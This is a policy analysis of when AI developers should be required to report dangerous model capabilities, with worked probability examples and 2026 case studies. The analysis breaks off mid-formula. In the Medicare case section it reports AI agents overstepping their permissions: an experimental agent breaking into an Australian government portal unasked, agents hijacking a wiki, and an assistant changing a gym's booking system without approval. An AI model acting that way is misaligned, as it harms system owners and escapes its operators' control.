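The Code's suspicion standard is narrow. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must report once they become aware that a model "is reasonably suspected to have caused" a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The disruption must already have happened, and the suspicion concerns only the model's role in it. No AI law in force requires a developer to report a capability that it merely suspects.

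A "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must report or add safeguards unless it can show that the model is safe enough. This makes the standard hard to rank by the strength of evidence it requires. A company that has run no tests would have to act because it can't rule anything out, but it would have nothing to report under a reasonable-belief standard because it has no grounds for suspicion.

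The two versions of reasonable belief could produce different results. Suppose a model breaks into four of ten practice networks, and the company's managers sincerely think that the networks were too easy. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the reporting clock when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If Illinois applied that wording to capabilities, the test log would probably be enough to start it, whatever the managers thought. H.R. 9477, a U.S. House bill, depends on what the developer "knows, or reasonably believes", so the managers could argue that they never believed the model had the capability. A court might treat the phrases as equivalent, but Congress could avoid the argument by using the Illinois wording.

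In another respect, H.R. 9477's reporting threshold is quite easy to meet. Its clauses on cyberattack and weapons cover capabilities that "could" materially help an attacker, so the developer has to be fairly sure that the model has the ability, but not that anyone will misuse it. The clause on automated research is stricter because it requires evidence that a model "has demonstrated" the ability. A developer could correctly predict from a half-finished training run that the final model will be able to do its engineers' work and still have nothing to report under that clause.

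### What counts as discovery, and whose discovery

SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets reporting deadlines that run from when a developer discovers an incident, but does not define "discover". In January 2026 two lawyers, Gray and Noveroske, listed the word among the undefined terms that trigger reporting deadlines and advised companies' legal departments to define it. This is sensible advice for a company, but it means each company sets its own rule for when a report is late. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, describes what to submit but gives no guidance on when discovery occurs.

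The date of discovery can depend heavily on how discovery is defined. In a hypothetical case, a tester gets a model to break into a well-defended network on 1 March, and a colleague repeats the result on 4 March. The head of safety reads their note on 12 March, and the company's review committee accepts the finding on 26 March.

| Event that counts as discovery | Date | Report due under a 7-day clock |
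|---|---|---|
| Tester sees the result | 1 March | 8 March |
| Colleague repeats it | 4 March | 11 March |
| Head of safety reads the note | 12 March | 19 March |
| Committee accepts the finding | 26 March | 2 April |

The definition moves the report by 25 days, although the clock is the same length in every row.

New York's law requires a developer to report within 72 hours of either "a determination" that an incident has occurred or learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has, according to the text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The facts will nearly always come before the determination. If a developer may choose between them, it can wait for its committee's determination, and the reasonable-belief test has no effect. The legislature presumably meant whichever comes first, but the law doesn't say so.

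The FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives, and the Illinois law could both make urgent reports due later than ordinary ones. The deadline for an ordinary incident runs from reasonable belief, but the deadline for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death runs from when the developer "discovers" it. On the dates above, if the evidence supports a reasonable belief on 4 March, the ordinary report is due on 7 March. If "discovers" means the committee's decision, the urgent report is due on 27 March. A court would probably avoid that reading, but using the same verb for both deadlines would remove the problem.

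None of these texts settles whose knowledge counts as the company's. American courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, which would date the company's knowledge to the tester's result on 1 March. That is the earliest possible date but the least workable, because a junior tester may not realise what the result means. The Illinois General Assembly's whistleblower rules define a better group. They protect a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A capability law could provide that a company learns a fact when any such employee learns it, but it would need to add contractors, since outside evaluators do much of the testing.

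Individual employees can already report on weaker evidence than would oblige their employer to report. Under SB 53, a covered employee may go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority with "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A good-faith belief is enough to use the company's own anonymous channel. Neither route requires harm to have occurred. A red-teamer could therefore lawfully tell the state about a dangerous capability that the company had no duty to report.

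### Safeguards before proof

Developers already take expensive decisions without proof that a model is dangerous. Three releases show what they relied on.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections against weapons misuse and theft of the model's weights. It said it could no longer rule out that the model had passed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. Part of the evidence was a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

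In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate software for its user, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI based the decision partly on how its models were progressing, since earlier that year it had described them as on the cusp of giving novices that kind of help.

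GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company again lacked definitive evidence, in this case that the model could carry out attacks from start to finish without help. But it had for the first time trained a model directly to find software vulnerabilities, and it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI also said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached a higher level.

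The evidence was strongest for Claude Opus 4, where Anthropic had measured a difference between two groups. A "cannot rule out" duty would have required a report in all three cases, but a duty based on reasonable belief might not have required any, even for Claude Opus 4.

Waiting would not have helped much. Almost nine months after Anthropic's decision, Hong and colleagues published a laboratory trial that included Claude Opus 4 among its models, and the results still neither confirmed nor ruled out the concern.

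A law could require a developer to file a capability report whenever it applies stricter safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger. The decision to apply them has a date and leaves records, and the developer has already done the analysis. But the rule would miss careless developers, who never take the precaution. The trigger would also have to be the internal decision, since Anthropic and OpenAI announced these three decisions only when they released the models.

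### Adding up partial evidence

Several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, and the arithmetic is simple enough for a reporting rule to use. Suppose a developer initially thinks a new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. The model then tests positive on a test that is positive for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. That result is eight times as likely if the model is dangerous, and this number is called the likelihood ratio.

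The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the test = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 2% chance is odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.020. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 0.163, which converts back to a probability of 0.163 ÷ 1.163, or about 14%. If a second, independent test is positive for 60% of dangerous models and 15% of harmless ones, a positive result multiplies the odds by 4, to 0.653, and raises the probability to about 40%.

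After the two tests, the estimated probability that the model is dangerous is twenty times the initial estimate, but still below 50%. If a court took "reasonable belief" to mean a probability above 50%, the developer would have no duty to report. A suspicion standard set at 10%, for example, would have required a report after the first test.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure.

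| Starting probability | After the first positive test | After both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 14% |
| 2% | 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 47% | 78% |

Two developers with identical results could disagree in good faith about whether they must report if their starting estimates differ. A regulator could make this less likely by asking each developer to write down its estimate before testing, or by setting a common estimate for models of a given size.

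The multiplication works only if the tests are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the model was dangerous, the result of one test would not help predict the result of the other. Real tests overlap. Two biology benchmarks may draw on the same textbooks, or one team may write both with the same blind spots. A second test identical to the first would add no evidence. Suppose instead that, among models that passed the first test, 90% of the dangerous ones and 75% of the harmless ones also pass the second. A second pass is then only 1.2 times as likely if the model is dangerous. It raises the probability of danger from 14% to about 16%, whereas multiplying the odds by four would have given about 40%.

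Overlap between tests can also hide a dangerous capability. If several tests use the same weak prompts, they may all miss it, and a developer that treats each negative result as independent evidence will be far too confident.

The calculation should also include negative results. If the second, independent test is negative, the probability falls from 14% to about 7%, which is still more than three times the initial 2%. False positives also become more likely as a developer runs more tests. If it runs ten independent tests that each flag 10% of harmless models, a harmless model has a 65% chance of at least one positive. Someone told only that at least one test was positive should therefore raise the probability from 2% to about 3%.

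Officials need all the results. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, Chaudhry (2024) commented on the quarterly reporting rule that the Commerce Department never finalised. He asked for the raw data from red-teaming, or at least the range and distribution of results, because companies usually report averages. An average can hide the one attempt in fifty in which the model gave a complete answer. He also wanted reports to include results that testers had set aside as anomalies, and anonymised profiles of the testers. The profiles would help officials weigh negative results, since one from a biologist who has worked with dangerous viruses is much better evidence than one from a generalist.

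### Filing before the facts are complete

A developer that must report early needs a form it can complete with the information it has at that point. The Illinois General Assembly requires only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. H.R. 9477 asks for more, including causes and implications for national security, as far as the developer knows them, but it also lets the developer list "reasonably suspected" implications. The bill's reporting duty begins only when the developer has a belief, though the report can include suspicions.

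None of these texts requires the developer to state how confident it is, so an official who receives a one-page notice may not know whether the developer sees a 5% or a 90% chance that the model has the capability. The Frontier Model Forum's complaint that early reports are unreliable would be much weaker if each report stated that chance. A first notice might state that the model broke into two well-defended networks, that the testers put the chance that it has crossed the company's threshold at about 15%, and that the full evaluation will finish on 30 April. Such a notice would take perhaps an hour to write, and it would give the government a date on which to follow up.

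The rules on updates vary:

- The California Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly say that a developer "may" file an amended report, so a first notice could be the last that the state hears.
- H.R. 9477 makes supplements compulsory when "additional material information" becomes available, but sets no dates, and the developer is the first to judge what is material.
- The EU's Code requires an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days afterwards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

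Fixed dates are better for capabilities because an evaluation can stay unfinished indefinitely, with no outside event, such as the end of a power cut, to force an update. The Code's schedule would need one change, since a capability isn't resolved in the way an incident is. The final report could instead fall due when the developer completes the evaluation it named in the first notice, or after six months if the evaluation is still unfinished.

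Some early notices will turn out to be wrong, and developers need a way to withdraw them. H.R. 9477 has no withdrawal clause. A developer could file a supplement explaining that the concern was unfounded, but congressional leaders, who would hear of an urgent report within 48 hours, might not receive the supplement for 30 days.

The bill limits the legal consequences of a mistaken notice. Nobody may use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and no government may use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it. The report is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and filing it does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. Agencies may still use the information to respond to a risk, and anyone may still bring a case against the developer based on independent evidence.

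As an exception, the Secretary may use a report to check compliance with the reporting duty itself. For example, a notice that arrives on 2 April and gives 1 March as the date of discovery is evidence that the company reported late. This exception is reasonable, but it gives a company that has missed the deadline a reason to stay silent or to give a later discovery date.

The bill's "Good-faith reporting" section allows incomplete reports but does not protect a developer whose honest report proves wrong. Elsewhere in the bill, good faith is only a factor that may reduce a fine. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A capability law could adopt the same exemption and let a developer withdraw a notice by explaining what changed its mind. Officials should keep the withdrawn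 notice on file, because another developer might later report the same thing.

### Near misses

A near miss can be good evidence of a capability because it shows what a model did for a real user. H.R. 9477's clause on near misses includes "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user" as an example of luck.

Suppose a chemistry student asks a model increasingly specific questions out of curiosity, and the model's filters fail. She ends up with workable instructions for a nerve agent, reads them with alarm and closes the window. Nothing the developer did prevented an attack, and the next person to ask might want one. The drafters seem to have had this kind of case in mind, but the clause also requires that harm was "reasonably likely", and harm from a student who never wanted to hurt anyone was not likely at all. The drafters probably meant that harm would be likely with a different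 user. They should say so, because otherwise the clause would not cover this case.

The clause has two other problems. It does not apply if the developer's safeguards played any part, so a developer could avoid reporting by showing that a filter had blocked one message out of twenty. The test is also doubly uncertain, since the developer must reasonably believe that something else was reasonably likely. Requiring a report whenever a model gives a user substantially complete help with a listed weapon, whatever the user then does, would avoid both problems.

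Tests produce another kind of near miss, when a model scores just below a threshold. In the invented example above, the threshold was three break-ins out of ten networks. A model that would break into 30% of such networks in the long run has a 38% chance of scoring two or fewer on a set of ten. A score of exactly two is almost as likely from a model that would break into only 10% of them (19%) as from the 30% model (23%). A score of two is therefore weak evidence either way, and a developer that records it as a pass is reading too much into it.

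A score within one success of the threshold is ambiguous, so a rule could require the developer to either repeat the test on new networks within two weeks or file a first notice.

### What expert suspicion adds

Triggers that rely on tests can find only what somebody thought to test for. Human judgement is the main defence against the rest. Chaudhry argues that researchers and subject experts inside AI companies are the most likely to encounter a dangerous capability first, and that they often understand a model's behaviour in ways that a standard report leaves out. A virologist may notice that a model has suggested a shortcut that is in no textbook, and that no benchmark tests for because nobody knew it existed.

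Chaudhry proposes that companies report "unforeseen system behaviors", meaning dual-use capabilities that no one would reasonably expect from the work they had planned, within one week of discovery. Their staff would also have a confidential channel to the government for cases in which the company misrepresents a finding or experts honestly disagree about what it means. His definition of unforeseen behavior needs no list of dangers, because it compares what happened with what the company predicted. But companies would not have to report dangers they had predicted, such as an ability to attack power stations, so the duty could only supplement thresholds for known dangers.

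Experts also need time to look for unexpected behaviours. A safety framework outline by METR (2025), based partly on the EU's Code of Practice, calls for open-ended testing to find them. Without such a requirement, a company could assign all its specialists to run fixed benchmarks, and a duty to report their suspicions would produce very few reports.

There are four serious objections to a duty based on suspicion:

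- It is vague. Experts differ in temperament, and "suspicion" might mean a passing thought or a month of sleepless nights.
- Nobody can audit it. A regulator can rerun a test but cannot rerun a feeling, and a company can truthfully say that no one wrote anything down.
- Companies can ignore it, by hiring less anxious experts or discouraging staff from putting worries in email.
- Experts can overuse it, since a person who fears blame for missing a catastrophe has every reason to report everything.

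These objections are strong against a law that requires companies to report whatever their experts suspect. They are weaker against a law under which an expert's action triggers the report, because actions leave a record.

A developer could use a named panel to decide when a suspicion should be reported. It would give the regulator the names and qualifications of, say, five specialists in each domain, some from outside the company. The specialists would see the evidence at fixed points in training and testing, and each would vote in writing on whether there was a real chance that the model was dangerous. The number of votes needed for a report matters a great deal. If each expert would raise a concern about 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and they judge independently, then requiring one vote out of five would trigger reports on about 99% of dangerous models and 41% of harmless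 ones. Requiring three votes would reduce those figures to about 68% and 1%.

| Votes that trigger a report | Dangerous models reported | Harmless models reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 1% |

Requiring two votes looks like a good compromise on these invented figures. Requiring a majority, as most committees do, would miss almost a third of the dangerous models. In practice the experts would read the same transcripts and talk to each other, so their judgments would not be independent and the panel would do worse than in the table. Having them vote before any discussion would help.

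A written record of dissent is cheaper and would suit smaller companies. Whenever a developer concluded that a model was below a threshold, it would have to record which qualified staff disagreed, when and why. H.R. 9477 would already let the Secretary inspect a developer's records and take sworn testimony, so an inspector could compare the dissents with the company's reports. The record would show that the company knew of the concern, whether or not the dissenter was right, and its date would settle most arguments about when the company discovered the capability.

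A rule could require the company to send a short notice with both views if a qualified employee puts a concern in writing and the company does not resolve it with new evidence within 14 days. The 14 days leave time for ordinary disagreement, since most worries in a test team disappear after a few more hours of work. The rule would also take the decision away from a manager who would prefer to wait. However, employees may not want to put their names to a concern, especially near a release, so the confidential channel would still be necessary.

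## When each trigger would have fired in cases from 2026

Expert panels, capability thresholds and uplift trials are easier to judge against real events, and three from 2026 have enough published documents to use. The first involves Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that proved exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The second involves GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cyberattack. In the third, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by the Australian government.

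| Case | Threshold | Uplift | Suspicion | First known notice to a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Depends on who set the threshold | No trial, so no date | Probably by mid-March | Before 7 April, voluntary |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September at the latest | No trial, so no date | 6 August at the latest | Public post, 7 August |
| Medicare portal | Would not fire | Would not fire | Only about the model's behaviour, by 12 August | 10 September, voluntary |

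Companies publish the dates of their announcements, but somebody inside usually knew earlier. Nolan (2026) reported that when Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki, OpenAI employees had known for weeks. A legal deadline counted from discovery would therefore have started running before most of the dates below.

Hindsight also makes early triggers look better than they are. These cases are well documented because they turned out to matter, so a trigger that fires early gets credit for three good warnings. The reports it would have produced about harmless models are missing because nobody wrote those models up.

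None of the federal bills was law during these events, and H.R. 9477 did not exist until late June. The rest of this section treats each bill as if it had been in force and had covered the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The public record begins on 7 April, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

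Anthropic had spent the previous few weeks using the model to search for software flaws. The model found thousands that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in an operating system known for its security for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

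In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack in three of ten runs.

A law that relied on companies' own thresholds could have missed the cyber ability that led Anthropic to hold the model back, because the company's current policy has no cyber threshold.

Whether a regulator's threshold would have triggered a report would have depended on its scoring rule. The institute's result, three successes in ten, is exactly the passing score in the invented example used earlier. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so a repeat of the test could easily have fallen short.

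For early warning, it would make more sense to count a single completed run, because an attacker who fails can try again. A model with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of finishing at least one of ten runs, and a model with a 10% rate has a 65% chance. The institute also repeated one simulated attack, which shows how reliably the model can complete it but gives less evidence of how many different networks it could break into.

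**Uplift.** Anthropic did not publish a trial comparing people who had the model with people who did not. Experts and automated tools had already searched much of this code for years, which provides a rough substitute for a control group and makes a decent informal case for uplift. But Anthropic chose which examples to describe, and nobody knows what a human team with the same budget would have found.

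Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* later reported that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each. Again, no one measured how many they would have found without the model. A law that required a controlled trial before a report was due would have produced no report before the announcement and probably none since.

The **suspicion** trigger would have fired first, though no public document gives the day. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so Anthropic must have thought it remarkable by about mid-March. The cyber clause of H.R. 9477 does not require uplift, so if Anthropic had formed a reasonable belief on 17 March, it would have had to report by 24 March, two weeks before the announcement.

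The laws in force required much less. CNA reported in September that the United States had no broad duty to disclose alarming capabilities before they caused harm. SB 53's incident rules would not have applied, because nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it in the events Anthropic described. If Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risk of using the model internally, a summary of that assessment could have reached California up to three months later. The FRONTIER Act would not have required an urgent report either.

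### What a duty would have added to the briefings

Anthropic briefed senior US government officials anyway, before any external release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the company said it had briefed officials, including staff at the cybersecurity agency CISA, before launching Glasswing. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic had privately warned top officials about large-scale cyberattacks.

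These accounts leave the timing of the briefing uncertain by several weeks. A briefing "before any external release" would have come before partners received the model, while one before the launch of Glasswing could have come after partners had used it for weeks. A mandatory report would have had a date, which none of these accounts gives.

A mandatory trigger would also have made disclosure depend less on goodwill. Platformer reported that the government was then trying to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over a Pentagon contract, and that a judge had blocked the designation while the case continued. Anthropic briefed officials anyway. Another company in a lawsuit might have kept quiet on its lawyers' advice.

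But the briefing did not get the model to CISA, the agency that most needed it. Two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still lacked access, although some other agencies were using the model. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that CISA had received access about a week earlier, but that the White House had not set clear parameters for using it. A reporting law alone would not have fixed this. Private companies on Anthropic's partner list used the model to search their own systems for weeks while CISA, which helps protect power plants and banks, had no access.

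### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published more dates for Astra than Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early August | Internal tests over a few days show large gains in cyberattack ability |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes in the evening that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level |
| 7 August | OpenAI publishes that conclusion and pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security controls |
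| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that it now believes Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins the rollout |

Even here, OpenAI's accounts of the date of discovery differ by a day. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, dates the conclusion to the previous night. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, dates it to 7 August. One day hardly matters for a 15-day deadline, but it is a third of a 72-hour one.

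The choice between suspicion and belief matters much more.

| Clock starts when OpenAI... | 72-hour report due | 7-day report due |
|---|---|---|
| cannot rule out Critical (6 August) | 9 August, 25 days before rollout | 13 August, 21 days before rollout |
| announces that it believes Astra is Critical (1 September) | 4 September, one day after rollout began | 8 September, five days after rollout began |

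If a law had started the clock only at the firmer conclusion, OpenAI could have met either deadline and still filed its report after the rollout began. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on or before the day the rollout began only if the clock had started by 31 August.

The reporting clock may well have started by then. OpenAI had to finish its assessment before it could write the announcement and brief reporters, as it did on 1 September according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But outsiders cannot check this. A simple fix would be to require a report by the end of the clock or before release, whichever comes first. Companies often finish their assessments just before a release, so this rule would matter in many cases.

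OpenAI based its conclusion of 1 September on several kinds of evidence, judged together. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the problems during training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On these, Astra succeeded outright much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's earlier model. Experts also found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

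A fixed-score trigger would have fired on the first benchmark, but OpenAI could reasonably have disputed the result until it had built the second. OpenAI's own threshold fired once staff had weighed all the evidence, so the date depended on how long that took.

The law could also have required a report at a lower threshold, OpenAI's High level. That trigger would have fired in February, seven months before the rollout, when the company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also High, so by August officials would have learned nothing new from a notice that Astra had reached that level.

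**Uplift.** The Critical level concerns what a model can do without a person guiding it, so a comparison of people with and without the model does not fit. The closest equivalent would have been to give skilled human teams the same browser, operating system and amount of time as the model. OpenAI published only comparisons with its own earlier model, so this case gives no date for when an uplift trigger would have fired.

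H.R. 9477's cyber clause covers abilities that could materially help attackers, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's Critical level. On 7 August OpenAI was unsure whether Astra was Critical, but it had already reported "significant advancements" in cybersecurity and knew that the model's predecessors were High. By then, and perhaps earlier, it probably had a reasonable belief that Astra met the bill's wording. A developer can be unsure whether a model meets a high threshold but quite sure that it meets a lower one, so lowering the threshold can have much the same effect as lowering the standard of belief.

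The FRONTIER Act would not have required an urgent report, because nobody had stolen Astra, lost control of it or been harmed by it in these tests. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a transparency report when it deployed the model. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) on the day of the rollout, with a link to the full system card.

OpenAI's public warning on 7 August gave governments 27 days before the rollout. In that post, the company said it would work with relevant agencies to test the model, but did not mention having already briefed any of them. A confidential report that day could have included the scores and the experts' findings, which the public did not see until September. Even a voluntary federal review that began that day could not have used its full 30 days before the rollout.

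### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never intended to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it gained non-public access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

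The best timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises them. Dates are in Australian time. The first date is 18 June in US time, which is the date OpenAI gives.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
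| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 9 |

More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI noticed, and only better monitoring could have shortened that part. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and told a parliamentary hearing that it had reported a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

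A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29-day delay that followed. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", the same reason that companies give for opposing short deadlines. Yet the first notice was wrong on an important point. OpenAI's email said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords and similar secrets), and an official briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. The company's later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Four weeks of checking did not make the report reliable, and a short notice in mid-August followed by corrections would have served Australia better.

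OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded at the hearing that it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The last nine days of the delay occurred within the government. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff opened it almost 36 hours later. Services Australia confirmed the flaw and rated the incident "low" in impact. That rating makes sense for an ordinary break-in with no personal data involved, but it does not reflect that the intruder was an AI model acting without instructions, which was why the Prime Minister cared.

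### Would a capability trigger have covered it?

An uplift trigger probably would not have fired. Kwon described the break-in as "not super-sophisticated", and a competent human attacker could presumably have done the same, so the uplift would have been small. A cyber threshold would not have fired either. OpenAI had already treated its leading models as High for months, and breaking into one weakly protected portal is far from Critical.

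An expert who read the log would certainly have been alarmed by what the model was inclined to do without permission, though its ability to do it was unremarkable. A suspicion trigger limited to dangerous capabilities would not have covered that concern, and one that included any worrying behaviour would be an incident-reporting rule.

The incident rules would have differed on whether a report was due. SB 53 would not have applied, because nobody was hurt and the model evaded the portal's controls rather than its developer's. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied either, because it excludes incidents in structured testing. The FRONTIER Act does not require an injury. If "loss of control" covers an agent that breaks into a website unasked, the Act would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the email. H.R. 9477 would have required one by 19 August if the behaviour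 counted as evading human control.

But both bills send reports to the US Commerce Department. Australia would have learned of the break-in only if American officials had passed the report on. To protect foreign victims, a rule would need to require either whoever files the report or the US government to notify them.

Australia is planning its own rule, with legislation due in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the recommendations he accepted in November include mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. In the wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), however, the recommendation is only that the government "consider" such reporting.

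Its drafters will have to decide how serious an incident must be to require a report. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, issued a notice about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system without approval. The assistant reserved classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. As in the Medicare case, the agent exceeded its permission to finish a task. A rule about misaligned behaviour with no minimum level of seriousness would cover both.

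### Biology warnings that came to less than feared

The closest thing to a documented false alarm comes from 2025, when several developers warned within a few months that their models might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic took precautions over Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent in July. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 might give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release for a report that favoured regulation. Google warned on 1 August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge of some weapons scenarios to be "considered at early alert threshold". Google's threshold is a working example of a reporting line.

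A suspicion trigger would have produced at least four reports between May and August. That summer, Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with models from the same three companies, and people with AI completed the core tasks no more often than people without it. That result would have reassured an official who had read the reports and expected many newly capable amateurs.

An uplift trigger with a twofold threshold would have fired on Anthropic's planning exercise in May 2025, but not on the laboratory result published in February 2026.

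The four warnings in one summer were not followed by the jump in novices' practical laboratory skills that they might have suggested. That does not make the warnings false, because the trial was small and AI helped novices a lot with computer-based tasks. The companies also added safeguards, so the lack of an attack since then would not show that the models were harmless.

Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's warning about Astra used nearly the same words. Each company said it could not rule out that its model had passed a threshold. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion within four weeks, but Anthropic's is still unresolved more than a year later. Officials reading the two notices when they arrived could not have known which suspicion would be confirmed.

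## Weighing missed warnings against false alarms

Any trigger that catches nearly every dangerous model will also produce reports about harmless ones, so lawmakers have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each dangerous model reported.

### The trigger as a detector

A reporting trigger works like a medical test or a burglar alarm, and the same three measures describe it:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous capabilities that the trigger catches.
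- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless findings that it reports anyway.
- Precision is the share of reports that concern a truly dangerous capability.

Precision depends on the trigger and also on the base rate, which is how common dangerous findings are in the first place.

Suppose eight developers each test their newest model in six domains every quarter, producing 8 × 6 × 4 = 192 results a year. Suppose also that 2% of the results, an average of 3.84 a year, come from a model that really is dangerous in the tested domain. The table compares two hypothetical reporting triggers.

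| | Loose trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| Dangerous results reported | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Harmless results reported | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| Total reports a year | 22.5 | 4.6 |
| Precision | 16% | 59% |
| Dangerous results missed | 0.19 | 1.15 |

The loose trigger misses a danger about once every five years, and the strict one misses more than one a year. But the loose trigger makes 19 mistakes a year and the strict one makes three, so a regulator who only counted mistakes would choose the strict trigger. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) warn doctors against this method because it treats a missed illness and a needless treatment as equally bad.

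The loose trigger catches 95% of dangers, but five in six of its reports are wrong because harmless results outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1. People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* gives the example of a test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

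Axelsson, writing about software that detects network break-ins, thought security staff would learn to ignore an alarm that was wrong half the time, even if they had time to check every alert. By that standard the strict trigger barely passes and the loose one fails badly. But his evidence came from operators of power stations, steel mills and similar plants, since nobody had run the experiment on network security staff. An analyst who receives two reports a month and has weeks to study each is in a different position, so 16% precision may be tolerable.

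### How likely a danger must be

A simple rule gives the probability at which a developer should report. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed warning. A report is a false alarm only if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Silence does damage only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

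p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

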